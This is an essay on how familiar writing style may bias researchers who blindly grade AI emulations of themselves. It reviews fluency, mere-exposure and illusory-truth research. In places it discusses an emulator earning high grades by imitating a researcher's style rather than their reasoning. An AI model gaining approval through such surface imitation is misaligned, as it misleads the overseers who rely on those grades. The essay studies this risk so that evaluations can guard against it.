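# Familiar style as a hidden bias when researchers blindly review emulations of themselves

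## What blind self-review is and how familiar wording can bias it

Blind self-review tests an AI model built to think like a particular researcher. The researcher, called the original, grades a set of answers to a research question without knowing who or what wrote each one. Some of the answers come from the model, called the emulator, and others may come from a general-purpose model, colleagues or the original's own files. The organiser then matches the grades to the sources. If the original consistently grades the emulator's answers highest, that may suggest, but does not establish, that the emulator reasons well, or at least reasons as the original would.

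That conclusion may be wrong, because an emulator can learn the original's writing style without learning much of the thinking. People tend to like what is easy to read, and prose in a reader's own style should be very easy for them to read. So a reviewer may give a high grade because of the wording. The evidence for this worry comes mostly from psychology experiments on much simpler material than research arguments, and it is unclear how far the findings apply to such arguments.

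### Why ask the original at all

Much of the interest in emulators comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, say that a shortage of human researchers holds the field back, because it has far more promising directions than people to work on them. The essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* adds that working out how to build superintelligence safely might take a great deal of work, and that people might have to do it fast.

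One response is to copy researchers who are already good at the job. *What if we just simulate a bunch of alignment researchers* makes the simple case that the copies should do no worse than the real researchers would have done, and might run faster than real time. The essay then warns of "subtle devils in the details", starting with the difference between simulating a researcher and predicting one. This difference matters here because a language model trained to predict someone's text is rewarded for every predictable turn of phrase, whether or not it has learned anything about how that person solves problems.

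People have made fairly concrete plans along these lines. *Preparing for AI-assisted alignment research* suggests that researchers record their document histories, keystrokes, meetings and spoken commentary so that later models can imitate their workflows and thinking styles. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* bases its whole alignment plan on imitating one particular human. Outside alignment, Ni, Dernoncourt and colleagues (2026) object in *Personalized Auto-Research* that current AI co-scientists do not account for the individual scientist, although what counts as novel, valuable or feasible depends on who that scientist is.

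An emulator can be tested on questions that the person it emulates has already answered. The benchmark in *MirrorMind* (2025) covers 200 scientists, with 30 to 60 publications for each. One of its tasks gives a model an author's recent papers and asks it to pick the author's next paper from ten candidates. Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'* describes another such test, across 164 outcomes, in which chatbots trained on detailed information about individuals predicted those individuals' responses only slightly better than a generic chatbot persona did.

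There is no answer key for a problem the emulated researcher never tackled. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner avoided a similar difficulty in a study of automated alignment researchers by sticking to failures that public benchmarks already score, such as deception and sycophancy. But an emulator would be most useful where there is no benchmark, for instance in deciding whether a research direction is worth a year of work or whether an argument for a system's safety is flawed. In those cases, somebody has to read the emulator's answer and judge it.

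The researcher being emulated is the obvious person to review the emulation's answers. They have the expertise, and they can say with more authority than anyone else whether an answer matches how they would approach the problem. A colleague can judge the quality of an answer but can only guess whether the researcher would have given it.

### Why hide the source

Labels change how people judge identical text. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) took thirty passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one anecdote about a bus passenger in ninety-nine styles. They had GPT-4 write a counterpart to each and asked 556 people which of the two better matched the named style. People chose the AI passage 47.8% of the time with correct labels, 55.3% with no labels, and 61.5% with swapped labels, which presented the AI passage as the human one. Because the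 passages stayed the same, the labels account for the 13.7-percentage-point difference between the correct and swapped conditions.

Some of that swing may be prestige, since the human label carried Queneau's name and the follow-up runs with neutral labels used only AI judges. The question was also about fit to a style, not quality of reasoning. Still, results for two of the styles suggest that labels may do the most harm when readers have no clear rule to check. One style was a lipogram, a text that avoids a chosen letter, and GPT-4's version broke the rule nine times. With a false human label, 6 of 33 readers chose it, compared with 12 of 31 who saw the true label. Another style, apocope, cuts off the ends of words, and readers have to decide for themselves what counts as doing it well. There, the false label raised the AI version's share by 22 points. These groups are tiny, so this is only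 a hint, but grading an answer to an open research question is much more like judging apocope than checking a lipogram.

The size of the effect varies across other experiments. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), 500 people rated the quality of advice, which averaged 3.91 when labeled as human and 3.60 when labeled as AI. The actual source had a larger effect in the opposite direction, with AI-written advice averaging 4.05 and human-written advice 3.46, whatever the label. *Know Your Author* (2026), a preregistered experiment with 254 participants, found no reliable effect of labels on ratings of very short stories, although readers assumed that stories labeled as human had taken far longer to write.

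Hiding the source takes little effort, though, and the researcher being emulated has more at stake than a stranger reading short fiction. They may want the project to succeed or resent the idea of a copy, and either feeling could affect the grades they give.

People still guess who wrote a text when its label is removed. Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, showed 69 readers with machine-learning expertise abstracts written by humans, written by models, and written by humans then edited by a model. The readers could not reliably tell which was which, but they were confident in their guesses. Their beliefs about AI involvement affected their ratings whether or not those beliefs were correct. A researcher who blindly reviews emulations of themselves will have similar hunches.

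### The same argument in different words

Suppose the organiser hides the source perfectly. The words are still there. To see what they can do, it helps to separate style, meaning features of wording and layout that can change while the claims and the steps between them stay the same, from reasoning, which is those claims and steps. Here is a short argument as a chatty researcher might put it:

> Suppose the model misbehaves only on inputs unlike anything in training. Our tests all look like training, so it passes them all and we learn basically nothing about this failure.

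A more formal writer might put it like this:

> Every input in the evaluation set resembles the training data, so a model that misbehaves only on inputs unlike its training data would pass. Passing therefore gives almost no evidence about whether a model fails in this way.

The premises and the conclusion are the same, and so is the step between them. Only the style differs. Now a broken argument in the chatty style:

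> Say the model only misbehaves on inputs unlike anything in training. Our tests all look like training. So if it passes every one of them, we can basically rule this failure out.

This version shares most of its words with the chatty original but reverses the inference. A chatty researcher who grades on reasoning alone should give the two sound versions the same mark and fail the broken one. The worry is that in blind self-review, the researcher might rate the chatty version above the formal one even though its reasoning is no better or, much worse, rate the broken version above the formal one.

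Style and reasoning are not always this easy to separate. "Basically nothing" and "nothing" are different claims, so hedges are part of the reasoning even when they look like verbal tics. A researcher's favourite way of framing a problem is partly a habit of speech and partly a habit of thought. Attempts to score emulators run into this problem. *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?* (2026) uses a five-point rubric that gives a 3, "Surface Imitation", to a solution in generic academic style that lacks the author's "intellectual fingerprint". That distinction is sensible, but one of the rubric's cognitive dimensions is keyword style, which covers terminology and linguistic habits, so a model can earn marks for thinking like the author by using the author's vocabulary.

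### How ease turns into a good grade

Processing fluency is the feeling of ease that comes with perceiving, reading or understanding something. In *Fluency shapes evaluations*, Winkielman, Jasko and Yoo (2025) distinguish perceptual fluency, the ease of making out what is in front of you, from conceptual fluency, the ease of grasping its meaning. Conceptual fluency presumably matters more for someone reading typed answers. Familiarity is the sense of having met something before, with or without recalling where. Misattribution is treating ease from one source as evidence about something else.

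*Processing Fluency and Aesthetic Pleasure* (Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman, 2004) describes a 1990 experiment in which participants saw a rapid list of words and then a target word behind visual noise. When the noise was lighter, making the word easier to read, people were more likely to say wrongly that it had been on the list. They took this ease as a sign that they remembered the word. The mistake went away when participants knew that the experimenters were varying the clarity.

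For an original reading an emulator's answer, the chain would run as follows.

The bias starts when a text matches patterns the reader has already learned, even if it doesn't repeat anything they have read. In an experiment that Reber and colleagues review, people studied letter strings that followed an artificial grammar, and later they liked new strings that obeyed the grammar more than new strings that broke it. An emulator's answer is closely analogous because its sentences are new but follow the original researcher's own patterns of writing.

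The match makes the text easier to process. When other experimenters let letter strings emerge slowly from behind a black mask, people identified the grammatical ones sooner.

When something is easy to process, people quickly feel a slight pleasure. Recordings from facial muscles show more activity around the smiling muscle within three seconds of people seeing an easily processed picture, before they have given their judgment of it.

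Finally, the reader attributes the good feeling to the thing being judged. Winkielman and Fazendeiro tested this step in 2003 by showing people pictures after related or unrelated words. People liked the pictures more after related words, which make a picture easier to process. This preference disappeared among participants who were told that background music might be affecting their feelings, but remained among those told that the music might affect how easily things came to mind. So the preference seems to come from the pleasant feeling more than from the ease itself. In a blind review, the original researcher reads the chatty paragraph easily, feels slightly pleased and writes that it is well argued.

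In two better-known, related effects, people come to like things more after encountering them repeatedly (the mere-exposure effect) and judge repeated statements more likely to be true (the illusory truth effect).

It is unclear how much of this applies to an expert who spends twenty minutes on a page of argument. Most of the steps above rest on studies that used pictures and letter strings and measured liking, not judgements of reasoning. One study that Reber and colleagues cite also gives some direct reason to think that time weakens the effect. Circles with sharper contrast looked prettier at short exposures, but not when people had ten seconds to look. However, any circle is easy to see after ten seconds, while an unfamiliar way of putting a difficult point can stay awkward to the end of the page.

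Other findings add to this worry. Ease has a stronger effect when it is unexpected, as when the original reads a smooth answer to a question they expected to find hard going. Winkielman and colleagues note that relative fluency influences judgements of truth and preference, and a blind review sets answers side by side. They also describe a finding that people who barely know a set of faces prefer a blend of them, while people who know the faces well prefer the individual faces. We shouldn't assume that prose works the same way, but if it does, the averaged prose of a general-purpose model could please strangers and grate on the original. Text that sounds like the original would then have an advantage with them that it has with no other judge.

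The bias can also work against the emulator. Winkielman and colleagues point out that a reader who finds a text easy to read may conclude that its author is a skilled writer, or a simpleton. A researcher who believes that deep problems call for difficult prose might give an easily read answer a lower mark.

### Recognised text and text that merely feels right

Own-sounding text can gain by two routes, and they call for different remedies.

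Familiar wording can bias the review through recognition. The reviewer spots a pet phrase or a familiar example and thinks the text is their own, or the emulator's. Blinding has then failed, and the reviewer is open to the same biases as if the texts were labelled. The organiser can look for this with a blinding check, in which the reviewer guesses where each text came from.

On the other route, which is the harder half of the problem, the original doesn't recognise the text, but it feels right. The bias remains even though the original's guesses about authorship are no better than chance. A clean blinding check therefore cannot rule out a preference for familiar style, and an organiser would be wrong to report that it does.

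Better blinding could even strengthen the effect of fluency. According to Reber and colleagues, fluency has its strongest effect when people don't know why something feels easy to process, and people discount the feeling once they trace it to something irrelevant. Originals can try to correct for the bias only if they notice that they like a response because it sounds like them, and even then they may overcorrect.

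Asking the original whether anything seemed familiar will not establish whether familiarity biased the grade. Winkielman and colleagues distinguish felt fluency from unfelt fluency, in which processing runs smoothly without any conscious sense of ease but can still influence the evaluation. An original who sincerely answers "no" may therefore still have given a biased grade. A "yes" is ambiguous too, because ease can create a false sense of having seen something before, as it did with the words behind the noise. An original may claim a paragraph as their own simply because it is clear.

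A researcher may also prefer an answer because they already agree with its conclusion, regardless of its wording or the quality of its reasoning. They are unlikely to be able to distinguish this from a preference for familiar style through introspection, since people tend to process messages they agree with more fluently. An emulator trained on the researcher's papers will also often state their opinions in their own phrases.

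## How much familiarity raises liking

A text can feel easy partly because the reader has seen something like it before. Psychologists have studied the mere-exposure effect since the 1960s, mostly with nonsense words, shapes and faces. Repetition usually raises liking in these experiments, but only modestly, and some recent experiments found almost no effect. Liking may also fall after many exposures, which matters for researchers who have been reading their own prose for decades.

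### Zajonc's experiments

In *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (1968), the psychologist Robert Zajonc tested whether perceiving something repeatedly is enough to make people like it. He had 72 people look at made-up seven-letter words and say them aloud. Each person saw some words once and others two, five, ten or twenty-five times, for about two seconds each time. Zajonc then told them the words were Turkish adjectives and asked them to guess how good or bad each meaning was, on a scale from 0 to 6. The list included two words they had never seen. Zajonc varied which words each person saw often, so he could compare ratings of the same word after many exposures and after few. All twelve words got better ratings after five or more exposures than after two or fewer.

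The result could be explained by practice making a word easier to pronounce. So Zajonc repeated the experiment with Chinese-like characters, which people only had to look at, and found the same pattern for all but one of them. In another version, people saw yearbook photographs and rated how much they might like each man. The effect was slightly less consistent there, appearing for nine of the twelve faces.

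The first few exposures mattered most. Zajonc found that ratings rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of exposures, n:

liking = a + b × log(n)

Each doubling of the number of exposures adds the same amount of liking. Going from 1 exposure to 10 adds about 250 times as much as going from 1,001 to 1,010. Zajonc used this reasoning to explain why Amster and Glasman had found no effect when they repeated ordinary English words. People had already seen those words thousands of times, so ten more made no difference.

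### Liking what one does not recognise

Zajonc later tested whether people have to recognise something before familiarity can make them like it. In *Affective Discrimination of Stimuli that cannot be Recognized*, Kunst-Wilson and Zajonc (1980) showed 24 participants ten irregular octagons in dim light, flashing each one five times for a thousandth of a second each time. The participants then saw ten pairs, each with one old octagon and one new one, for a full second per pair. They said which they liked better and which they had seen before. They identified the old shape 48% of the time, which is about chance, but preferred it 60% of the time.

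This resembles what happens when a text feels right to a reader who can't say why. The participants were also fairly confident in their preferences. They chose the shape they had seen before 60% of the time when they were sure which one they liked, and 48% of the time when they said they were only guessing. If the same holds for prose, an original's confidence in a grade is not evidence that familiarity had no effect on that grade.

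That experiment had only 24 participants, though, and later findings conflict. A 1989 meta-analysis by Robert Bornstein found larger effects for things people had seen without being aware of them. But *Salience Theory of Mere Exposure* (Mrkva and Van Boven, 2020) cites more recent research suggesting that the effect may be smaller or absent when people are unaware of what they saw.

Liking can also spread from things people have seen to new things that resemble them, as it did with the letter strings that followed an artificial grammar. Gordon and Holyoak (1983) found the same with complex visual patterns made by distorting standard forms. How far liking carried over depended on the amount of distortion. If prose works similarly, an emulator that partly matches the original's style would gain part of the advantage.

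### How large the effect is

Bornstein's meta-analysis covered 208 experiments from the two decades after Zajonc's monograph. The average correlation between exposure and liking was r = 0.26, so exposure accounted for about 7% of the variation in liking. If ratings follow a bell curve and there are equally many for often-seen and rarely seen items, a randomly chosen rating of an often-seen item would be higher than one of a rarely seen item about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if exposure had no effect. If this effect carried over to blind self-review at full strength, it could decide between answers of similar quality, but it would rarely put a bad answer ahead of a good one.

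Repeated exposure raised liking more when people did not recognise the items and when experimenters mixed several items in one sequence. The effect weakened after many exposures. It also varied with the complexity of the items, how long people saw them, the delay before the ratings and the age of the participants.

The figure of 0.26 is probably too high. Kirby (2014), in *Mental Rehearsal Increases Liking for Repeatedly Exposed Stimuli*, lists several failures to find the effect and suspects that other researchers did not publish theirs. A meta-analysis of published experiments would miss those unpublished failures.

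Three large experiments also found a much smaller effect. In *Mere Exposure Effects on Implicit Stimulus Evaluation*, Van Dessel, Mertens and colleagues recruited 3,623 people online and showed them invented food brands or nonsense words, at least one of which came from Zajonc's own list. Participants saw each item up to twelve times and rated it on a nine-point scale. On average, they rated the more frequent item 0.13 points higher for words and 0.09 points higher for brands. With effects this small, only about 52 or 53 people in 100 would prefer the item they had seen more often, if nobody were indifferent. Indirect measures of liking, based on reaction times and similar tasks, also mostly showed small effects or none.

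Their results are also relevant to the octagons. The effect on ratings was reliable only among people who correctly remembered which item they had seen more often. The difference between these people and the rest was not reliable, so this doesn't show that memory is necessary. If it is necessary, though, text that only vaguely sounds like the original may gain very little. Phrases that the original knows well would then be the greater worry, and a blinding check is more likely to catch those.

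Jason Chow and colleagues found that familiarity had no effect on liking for faces, as Young (2022) describes in *Study challenges idea that we prefer faces we've seen more often*. They ran four experiments, each with 50 younger and 50 older adults. Participants saw 24 faces, some more often than others, and rated them five to ten minutes later along with 24 new ones. The data gave substantial evidence that repetition did not raise the ratings. Participants did rate younger faces higher than older ones, so the ratings could reflect a preference. Chow's team suggests that people may not want to say they like or dislike someone based on a photograph, but Zajonc had found a familiarity effect with photographs too.

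*Prior brief meditation reduces distractor inhibition during cognitive interference* reports another face experiment, in which people who had just meditated rated familiar faces higher, but the control group did not. The result is hard to interpret, but the effect with faces seems fragile.

Familiarity can also mean how much people know about someone. An earlier study had suggested that people like others less as they learn more about them. Horsham, Haydock-Symonds and colleagues (2025), in *Does learning more about others impact liking them?*, repeated that work with 801 students. The number of traits participants knew about a person made almost no difference to liking, with correlations between −0.05 and 0.06. This weakens one argument that familiarity breeds contempt, but the study did not test repeated exposure to the same words.

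### When more exposure stops helping

Zajonc's logarithmic curve keeps rising, though more and more slowly. Montoya, Horton and colleagues (2017), in *A re-examination of the mere exposure effect*, instead found a pattern consistent with an inverted U, in which liking rises with exposure and then falls. They estimated 268 curves from 81 articles. The typical curve had a positive slope and a negative squared term:

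liking = a + b × n − c × n²

Here b and c are both positive. At low numbers of exposures, the b term dominates and each exposure adds to liking. The squared term grows faster, so liking peaks at n = b/(2c) and then falls. If the peak came at 20 exposures, liking would return to its starting point at 40 and keep falling.

A negative squared term does not prove that liking falls, because a curve that rises and levels off, like Zajonc's, would also produce one. But there is other evidence that repetition eventually stops increasing liking. Van Dessel and colleagues note that earlier studies typically found a weaker effect after 10 to 20 presentations. In their own word experiments, participants who remembered the frequencies correctly preferred a word they had seen twice to one they had never seen, by 0.38 points, but showed no reliable preference for a word seen twelve times over one seen once.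 Zajonc describes an older experiment in which listeners disliked some unfamiliar rhythms, came to like them, and grew indifferent as the repetitions continued.

Montoya and colleagues found the inverted U for visual material but not for sounds, and only for exposures shorter than ten seconds or longer than a minute.

The timing of ratings may also matter. According to *Aesthetic Processing Differences Between Representational and Defamiliarized Photographic Images*, studies of mere exposure usually show people everything first and ask for ratings afterwards. In studies where people rate the same things at each repetition, ratings tend to drop. A blind self-review is more like the second kind of study, since the original grades one answer after another. Even if they enjoy their own style at first, they may be tired of it by the twentieth answer.

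### Why exposure might raise liking

Zajonc thought this happened because people are wary of new things. An animal is safer keeping its distance from something strange, and the wariness fades if nothing bad happens. To test this, Zajonc measured people's skin responses to nonsense words as a sign of arousal. New words produced the largest responses, which shrank with repetition and levelled off after seven or eight exposures. People also rated words, characters and faces they had never seen slightly below the middle of the scale, so exposure may have removed a mild dislike as much as it created a liking.

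The main rival explanation is fluency, in which repetition raises liking by making things easier to process. If so, anything else that makes processing easier should also raise liking, even when people see the item only once. Reber, Winkielman and Schwarz (1998), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Affective Judgments*, tested this with 109 people. Participants found pictures prettier after a brief matching image than after one that didn't match, and found shapes prettier when they stood out more sharply from the background. They also preferred shapes shown for longer.

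Reduced wariness can't easily explain why people find a new shape prettier against a sharper background contrast, because the shape is equally new either way. The viewing-time result is weaker evidence, since a longer look might also calm people. Together, these experiments give good reason to believe that ease alone can raise liking, but they don't show that ease is why repetition raises liking.

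If mere exposure raises liking by reducing wariness, a researcher's own style should have little advantage over a colleague's ordinary prose in blind self-review, because the researcher is presumably not wary of that prose. If it works by making text easier to read, the advantage could remain, but any easy-to-read answer would also benefit, including a clear one from a general-purpose model.

Mrkva and Van Boven point out that both explanations have trouble explaining why exposure raises liking more for neutral and pleasant things than for unpleasant ones. They argue that repetition makes an item stand out from its competitors. In one of their experiments, people saw some items nine times. They liked those items more when the other items had appeared fewer than nine times, and less when the others had appeared more than nine times. The absolute number of exposures had no significant effect.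 For blind self-review, this would mean that an answer in the original's style gains from being more familiar than the other answers in the set.

Kirby's experiments suggest that what people do with an item matters as well as how often they see it. In one, 367 students kept four letters in mind while watching those and other letters appear on a screen, nine times each. Afterwards, they tended to find the four letters more attractive than the others and to associate them more strongly with themselves. Researchers' experience of their own phrases is more like this than like watching slides, because they have searched for, chosen and revised those phrases.

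### After decades of one's own prose

Suppose an original has encountered their own style 10,000 times and a colleague's 100 times. The ratio is 100 to 1, compared with at most 25 to 1 among the words that Zajonc's participants had seen. If liking rises with the logarithm of exposure, the original should like their own style considerably more, and reading a few extra pages during the review would not change that. If liking follows an inverted U, they passed the peak long ago and should find their own style tiresome.

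Neither curve can be right for that many exposures, because the logarithmic one rises forever and the other predicts dislike that keeps growing. Zajonc stopped at 25 exposures, and some experiments that Mrkva and Van Boven discuss went up to 243, but both numbers are far below the exposures in a career of writing and rereading.

Some evidence from everyday life suggests that very long exposure doesn't have to end in boredom. In *BRAND*, a database of people's attitudes to brands, more familiar brands were better liked (r = 0.73). This is weak evidence that familiarity causes liking, because people buy and notice the brands they like. Zajonc cites a correlation of 0.84 between how common letters are and how much people like the look of them. Reverse causation is less likely to explain this result, since how often a letter is used doesn't depend on whether people like its look. But readers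 hardly notice individual letters, whereas authors notice their own tics and may be trying to get rid of them.

The effect of familiarity may even differ between features of the same text. A researcher could be sick of a phrase that appears in all their drafts but still be comfortable with the rhythm of their sentences. They might then mark an emulator down for overusing the phrase and up for matching the rhythm. Studies of how people judge their own voice or handwriting when they don't recognise it are closer to this situation than laboratory studies of repeated exposure. Organisers should be prepared for researchers to mark their own style down.

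## How ease of reading makes claims and arguments seem right

Familiar style can distort a review only if ease of reading affects what people think is correct as well as what they like. Otherwise, an original could enjoy an answer's prose and still fail it for a bad inference. There is good evidence that ease has this effect when people have seen a claim before. The evidence is much weaker when the claim is new and merely easy to read, as when an emulator argues something new in the original's style.

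### Repeated claims seem truer

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) gave the classic demonstration of the illusory truth effect in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*. Students came to three sessions, two weeks apart, and each time read 60 statements and marked on a scale how sure they were of each one's truth or falsity. All the claims sounded plausible, but few students would have known the answers. Examples were that lithium is the lightest of all metals (true) and that the People's Republic of China was founded in 1947 (false). Ratings rose for statements that were repeated across sessions, whether or not they were true, but did not change for the others.

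Later researchers have measured the effect either by comparing ratings of the same statement before and after repetition, or by comparing ratings of repeated and new statements in the final session. In *The truth about the truth* (2010), Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues pooled 51 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations with the first method and about 0.5 with the second.

The newest meta-analysis, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* by Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), is much larger, with 182 studies and 31,184 participants. They found signs that small studies showing little or no effect were missing from the literature. After correcting for this, they estimated the effect at 0.37 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44). If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of a repeated statement would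 be higher than one of a new statement about 60% of the time.

This literature is a bit suspect. An earlier review found that 96% of studies reported a statistically significant effect, more than one would expect even if the effect is real. Few of the studies had preregistered their analyses. Still, the effect is probably real, though modest, since it survived the correction and was no smaller in the studies that Ye and colleagues judged to be at low risk of bias.

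Judged truth also seems to hold up better than liking as repetitions increase. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people trivia statements up to 27 times. The statements seemed truer the more often people saw them, although the first repetition added the most. So an original who is bored with one of their favourite claims may find it no less believable.

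Repetition doesn't have to be word for word to make a statement seem true. Ye and colleagues found an effect of 0.63 when the second version kept the meaning but changed the wording, and 0.36 when the wording was identical. Only 16 of the 366 effect sizes came from reworded statements and the difference was not reliable, so this doesn't show that paraphrase works better, but there is no sign that it works worse. An emulator that restates the original's published opinions would then benefit even if it used new words, and rewriting its answer in a neutral style would not remove that benefit.

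Researchers might have some protection because they assess their own claims when they first write them down. In studies where people judged whether statements were true when they first saw or heard them, the later effect of repetition was only 0.10, compared with 0.47 where people just read or heard them. But this protection seems to wear off after about two days, and a researcher may have written the relevant paper years ago.

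### Knowledge helps, but not completely

Hasher and colleagues deliberately used statements that people would not know to be true or false, so their study could not show whether knowing the answer prevents the effect of repetition. Fazio and colleagues tested this in *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth* (2015) by including statements that contradicted common knowledge, such as the claim that a sari is the short pleated skirt worn by Scots. Repetition made people rate even these statements as truer.

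Researchers have since disagreed about whether people rely first on how easy a statement feels or on what they know. On the ease-first account, people call a statement true if it feels easy and search their memory only if it doesn't. On the memory-first account, they search their memory first and rely on ease only when they find nothing. Fazio and colleagues' data fitted the ease-first account better, but in their version of the memory-first account they assumed that people find it as easy to reject a falsehood as to confirm a truth. Without that assumption, the two accounts fit the existing data about equally well.

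Two newer experiments, with 324 people in total, supported the memory-first account. In one, repetition raised the share of "true" answers by 0.37 standard deviations for true statements, 0.25 for plausible falsehoods and 0.17 for blatantly implausible ones. In the other, helpful hints shown before some of the statements made people far more accurate but did not reliably change the effect of repetition. Knowledge seems to reduce the effect but not eliminate it.

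If memory does come first, a smooth sentence that misreports a well-known result in an original's own field should be unlikely to mislead them. The risk would be greatest where they lack knowledge, for example on whether an untested research direction will succeed.

Repetition can make a claim more believable even to people whose views it contradicts, as the title of *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* suggests. A claim can also seem truer once people forget that they were told it was false. In *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Unkelbach (2010) describe a 1992 experiment by Begg and colleagues, who told people that everything one of two voices said was false. People later rated statements from that voice as truer than new ones. In Ye and colleagues' pooled results, however, a clear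 sign that a statement was false made it seem less true later, on average. Still, an original may have considered and dropped many ideas. If an emulator proposes one of them again, the original may find it oddly plausible without remembering what was wrong with it.

### Making new claims easier to read

None of this shows that style affects how true a claim seems. Repetition makes a statement easier to process, but it also strengthens the links in memory between the things the statement is about. According to the referential theory, which Ye and colleagues discuss as an alternative or addition to the fluency account, people judge a statement true when it connects to a coherent set of associations. If this theory fully explained the effect of repetition, familiar phrasing would not make an unfamiliar argument seem more true. As with liking, researchers can test this by making a claim easier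 to read without repeating it.

Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz used colour to vary how easy text was to read in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth* (1999). They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B" on a white screen. Some statements were in blue or red, which are easy to see on white, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder to see. People judged the easy-to-see statements true more often, but the difference was only about 0.13 standard deviations, roughly a third of the corrected effect of repetition.

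The effect of visual contrast on judged truth may be smaller than earlier studies suggested. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, ran two online studies based on a 2008 experiment in which a clear statement seemed especially true after a run of faint ones. They found that neither high contrast nor an unexpected switch from faint to clear affected judged truth. People did read the high-contrast statements faster, so the manipulation had worked. When they combined their results with the published ones, the contrast effect looked less robust than psychologists had thought. This also weakens the idea that ease matters most when it is unexpected, at least for judgements of truth.

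Rhyme is closer to writing style than print colour is, because it is a property of the wording. In *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)* (2000), Matthew McGlone and Jessica Tofighbakhsh tested whether people find a saying more accurate when it rhymes. According to The American Scholar's *If It Talks Like the Truth*, they collected 30 unfamiliar rhyming sayings and replaced the last word of each with a synonym, so that "Caution and measure will win you treasure" became "Caution and measure will win you riches". People judged the rhyming originals to be more accurate descriptions of human behaviour. Cautioning people to separate the wording from the claim weakened this preference.

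The synonyms may not mean quite the same thing as the words they replaced, and a saying written to rhyme may also be better written in other ways than the edited version. Even so, this experiment is closer to blind self-review than most, since people were judging how accurate a claim was and the wording affected their judgement.

Familiar wording has a similar advantage. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (1999) describe earlier work in which American students judged the saying "opposites attract" to be more accurate than newly written sentences making the same claim. A researcher's own catchphrases might likewise make claims seem more accurate to that researcher. But the students may have been deferring to the saying's reputation as folk wisdom.

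Another wording effect has replicated poorly. Hansen and Wänke reported in 2010 that people are more likely to believe trivia statements worded concretely than abstractly. Henderson, Vallée-Tourangeau and Simons repeated the experiment twice with much larger samples, once in person and once online, in *The Effect of Concrete Wording on Truth Judgements*. Both times the effect was about a tenth of a standard deviation, well below the original estimate and too small to distinguish from zero.

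Daniel Oppenheimer tested longer passages, rather than single sentences, in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (2006). In the first experiment, 71 Stanford students read personal statements from applications to graduate school. Oppenheimer left some statements unchanged and replaced words in the others with the longest synonyms in a thesaurus. The more words he replaced, the less willing the students were to admit the applicant. They also found the altered statements harder to understand, and this difficulty statistically accounted for the lower admission ratings.

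Mechanically replacing words with long synonyms can spoil good prose, so the students may just have been marking down bad writing. Oppenheimer therefore also tested the reverse, by simplifying a sociology dissertation abstract full of long words. Readers rated the author as more intelligent when they read the simpler version. In another experiment, a hard-to-read font lowered readers' opinion of the author.

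Low printer toner had the reverse effect. When the print was visibly faint, readers rated the author as more intelligent, apparently because they blamed the toner for the difficulty and overcorrected. An original who notices their own style in an answer could also overcorrect and judge the answer too harshly.

All of these readers judged authors, or how accurately a saying describes people, and none judged whether a conclusion followed from its premises. The rhyme and long-word results also have much less evidence behind them than the repetition effect. When researchers rechecked whether ease of reading makes new statements seem truer, using print contrast and concrete wording, they found little effect. An organiser should probably expect style alone to have a small effect on judged correctness, and should worry more about answers that repeat claims the original already believes.

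### Does awkward text make readers more careful?

If smooth prose encourages people to accept an argument without checking it, awkward prose might make them think more carefully. This idea had strong support for a while. In *Overcoming Intuition* (2007), Alter, Oppenheimer and colleagues gave 40 Princeton students three short maths problems that invite a wrong answer. In a typical one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people think of 10 cents as the ball's price, but the answer is 5 cents. Of the students who read the problems in clear print, 90% got at least one wrong, compared with 35% of those who read them in small, faint italics.

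If this were right, an original doing a blind self-review would check answers in their own style less carefully than other answers. They would also be more likely to catch mistakes if the organiser printed all the answers poorly.

Hard-to-read fonts almost certainly don't make people reason better. In *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (2015), Meyer and colleagues pooled the original experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it. The fonts made no difference to how many problems people solved. They slowed people down slightly, but the extra time didn't improve their reasoning. Meyer and colleagues also found no effect on problem solving among people of different ability or in different settings.

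Hard-to-read print is therefore a poor safeguard. The pooled result also removes the best-known evidence that ease of reading makes people reason less carefully. Unfamiliar phrasing might still have a different effect from an unfamiliar typeface, because it may force readers to work out what the author means, whereas they can get used to a typeface in a minute without thinking about the content.

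### Experts and long arguments

Most participants so far have been students or online volunteers judging one sentence at a time. *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect* notes that most studies use trivia statements, though some have used consumer testimonials, opinions or false news stories. Ye and colleagues sorted the material in their meta-analysis into standard statements, headlines and claims, with no category for extended arguments. The effect was smaller for headlines (0.17) than for standard statements (0.41). They suggest that headlines may put readers on their guard, and a request to grade research probably does the same.

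In one of the few experiments with academic readers, J. Scott Armstrong rewrote passages from management journals to make them easier or harder to read while trying to keep the content the same (*Unintelligible Management Research and Academic Prestige*, 1980). The 32 faculty members who read them rated the research as more competent when the passages were harder to read. The study is small and old, and the professors were rating strangers' work, but the result conflicts with what Oppenheimer found among students and suggests that some experts take difficult prose as a sign of serious work.

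Both tendencies could lead an original who writes densely to favor dense prose. It can look serious to them, and it is easier for them to read than for an outsider. The professors in Armstrong's study had no such advantage with the passages they read.

An expert can check an argument in ways that nobody can check a bare statement like "City A is in Country B". They can test whether each step follows from the last, look for a counterexample, or notice that the author has left out the obvious objection. These checks let them base the grade on more than a feeling. On the memory-first account, ease of reading would matter only for whatever the checks leave unsettled.

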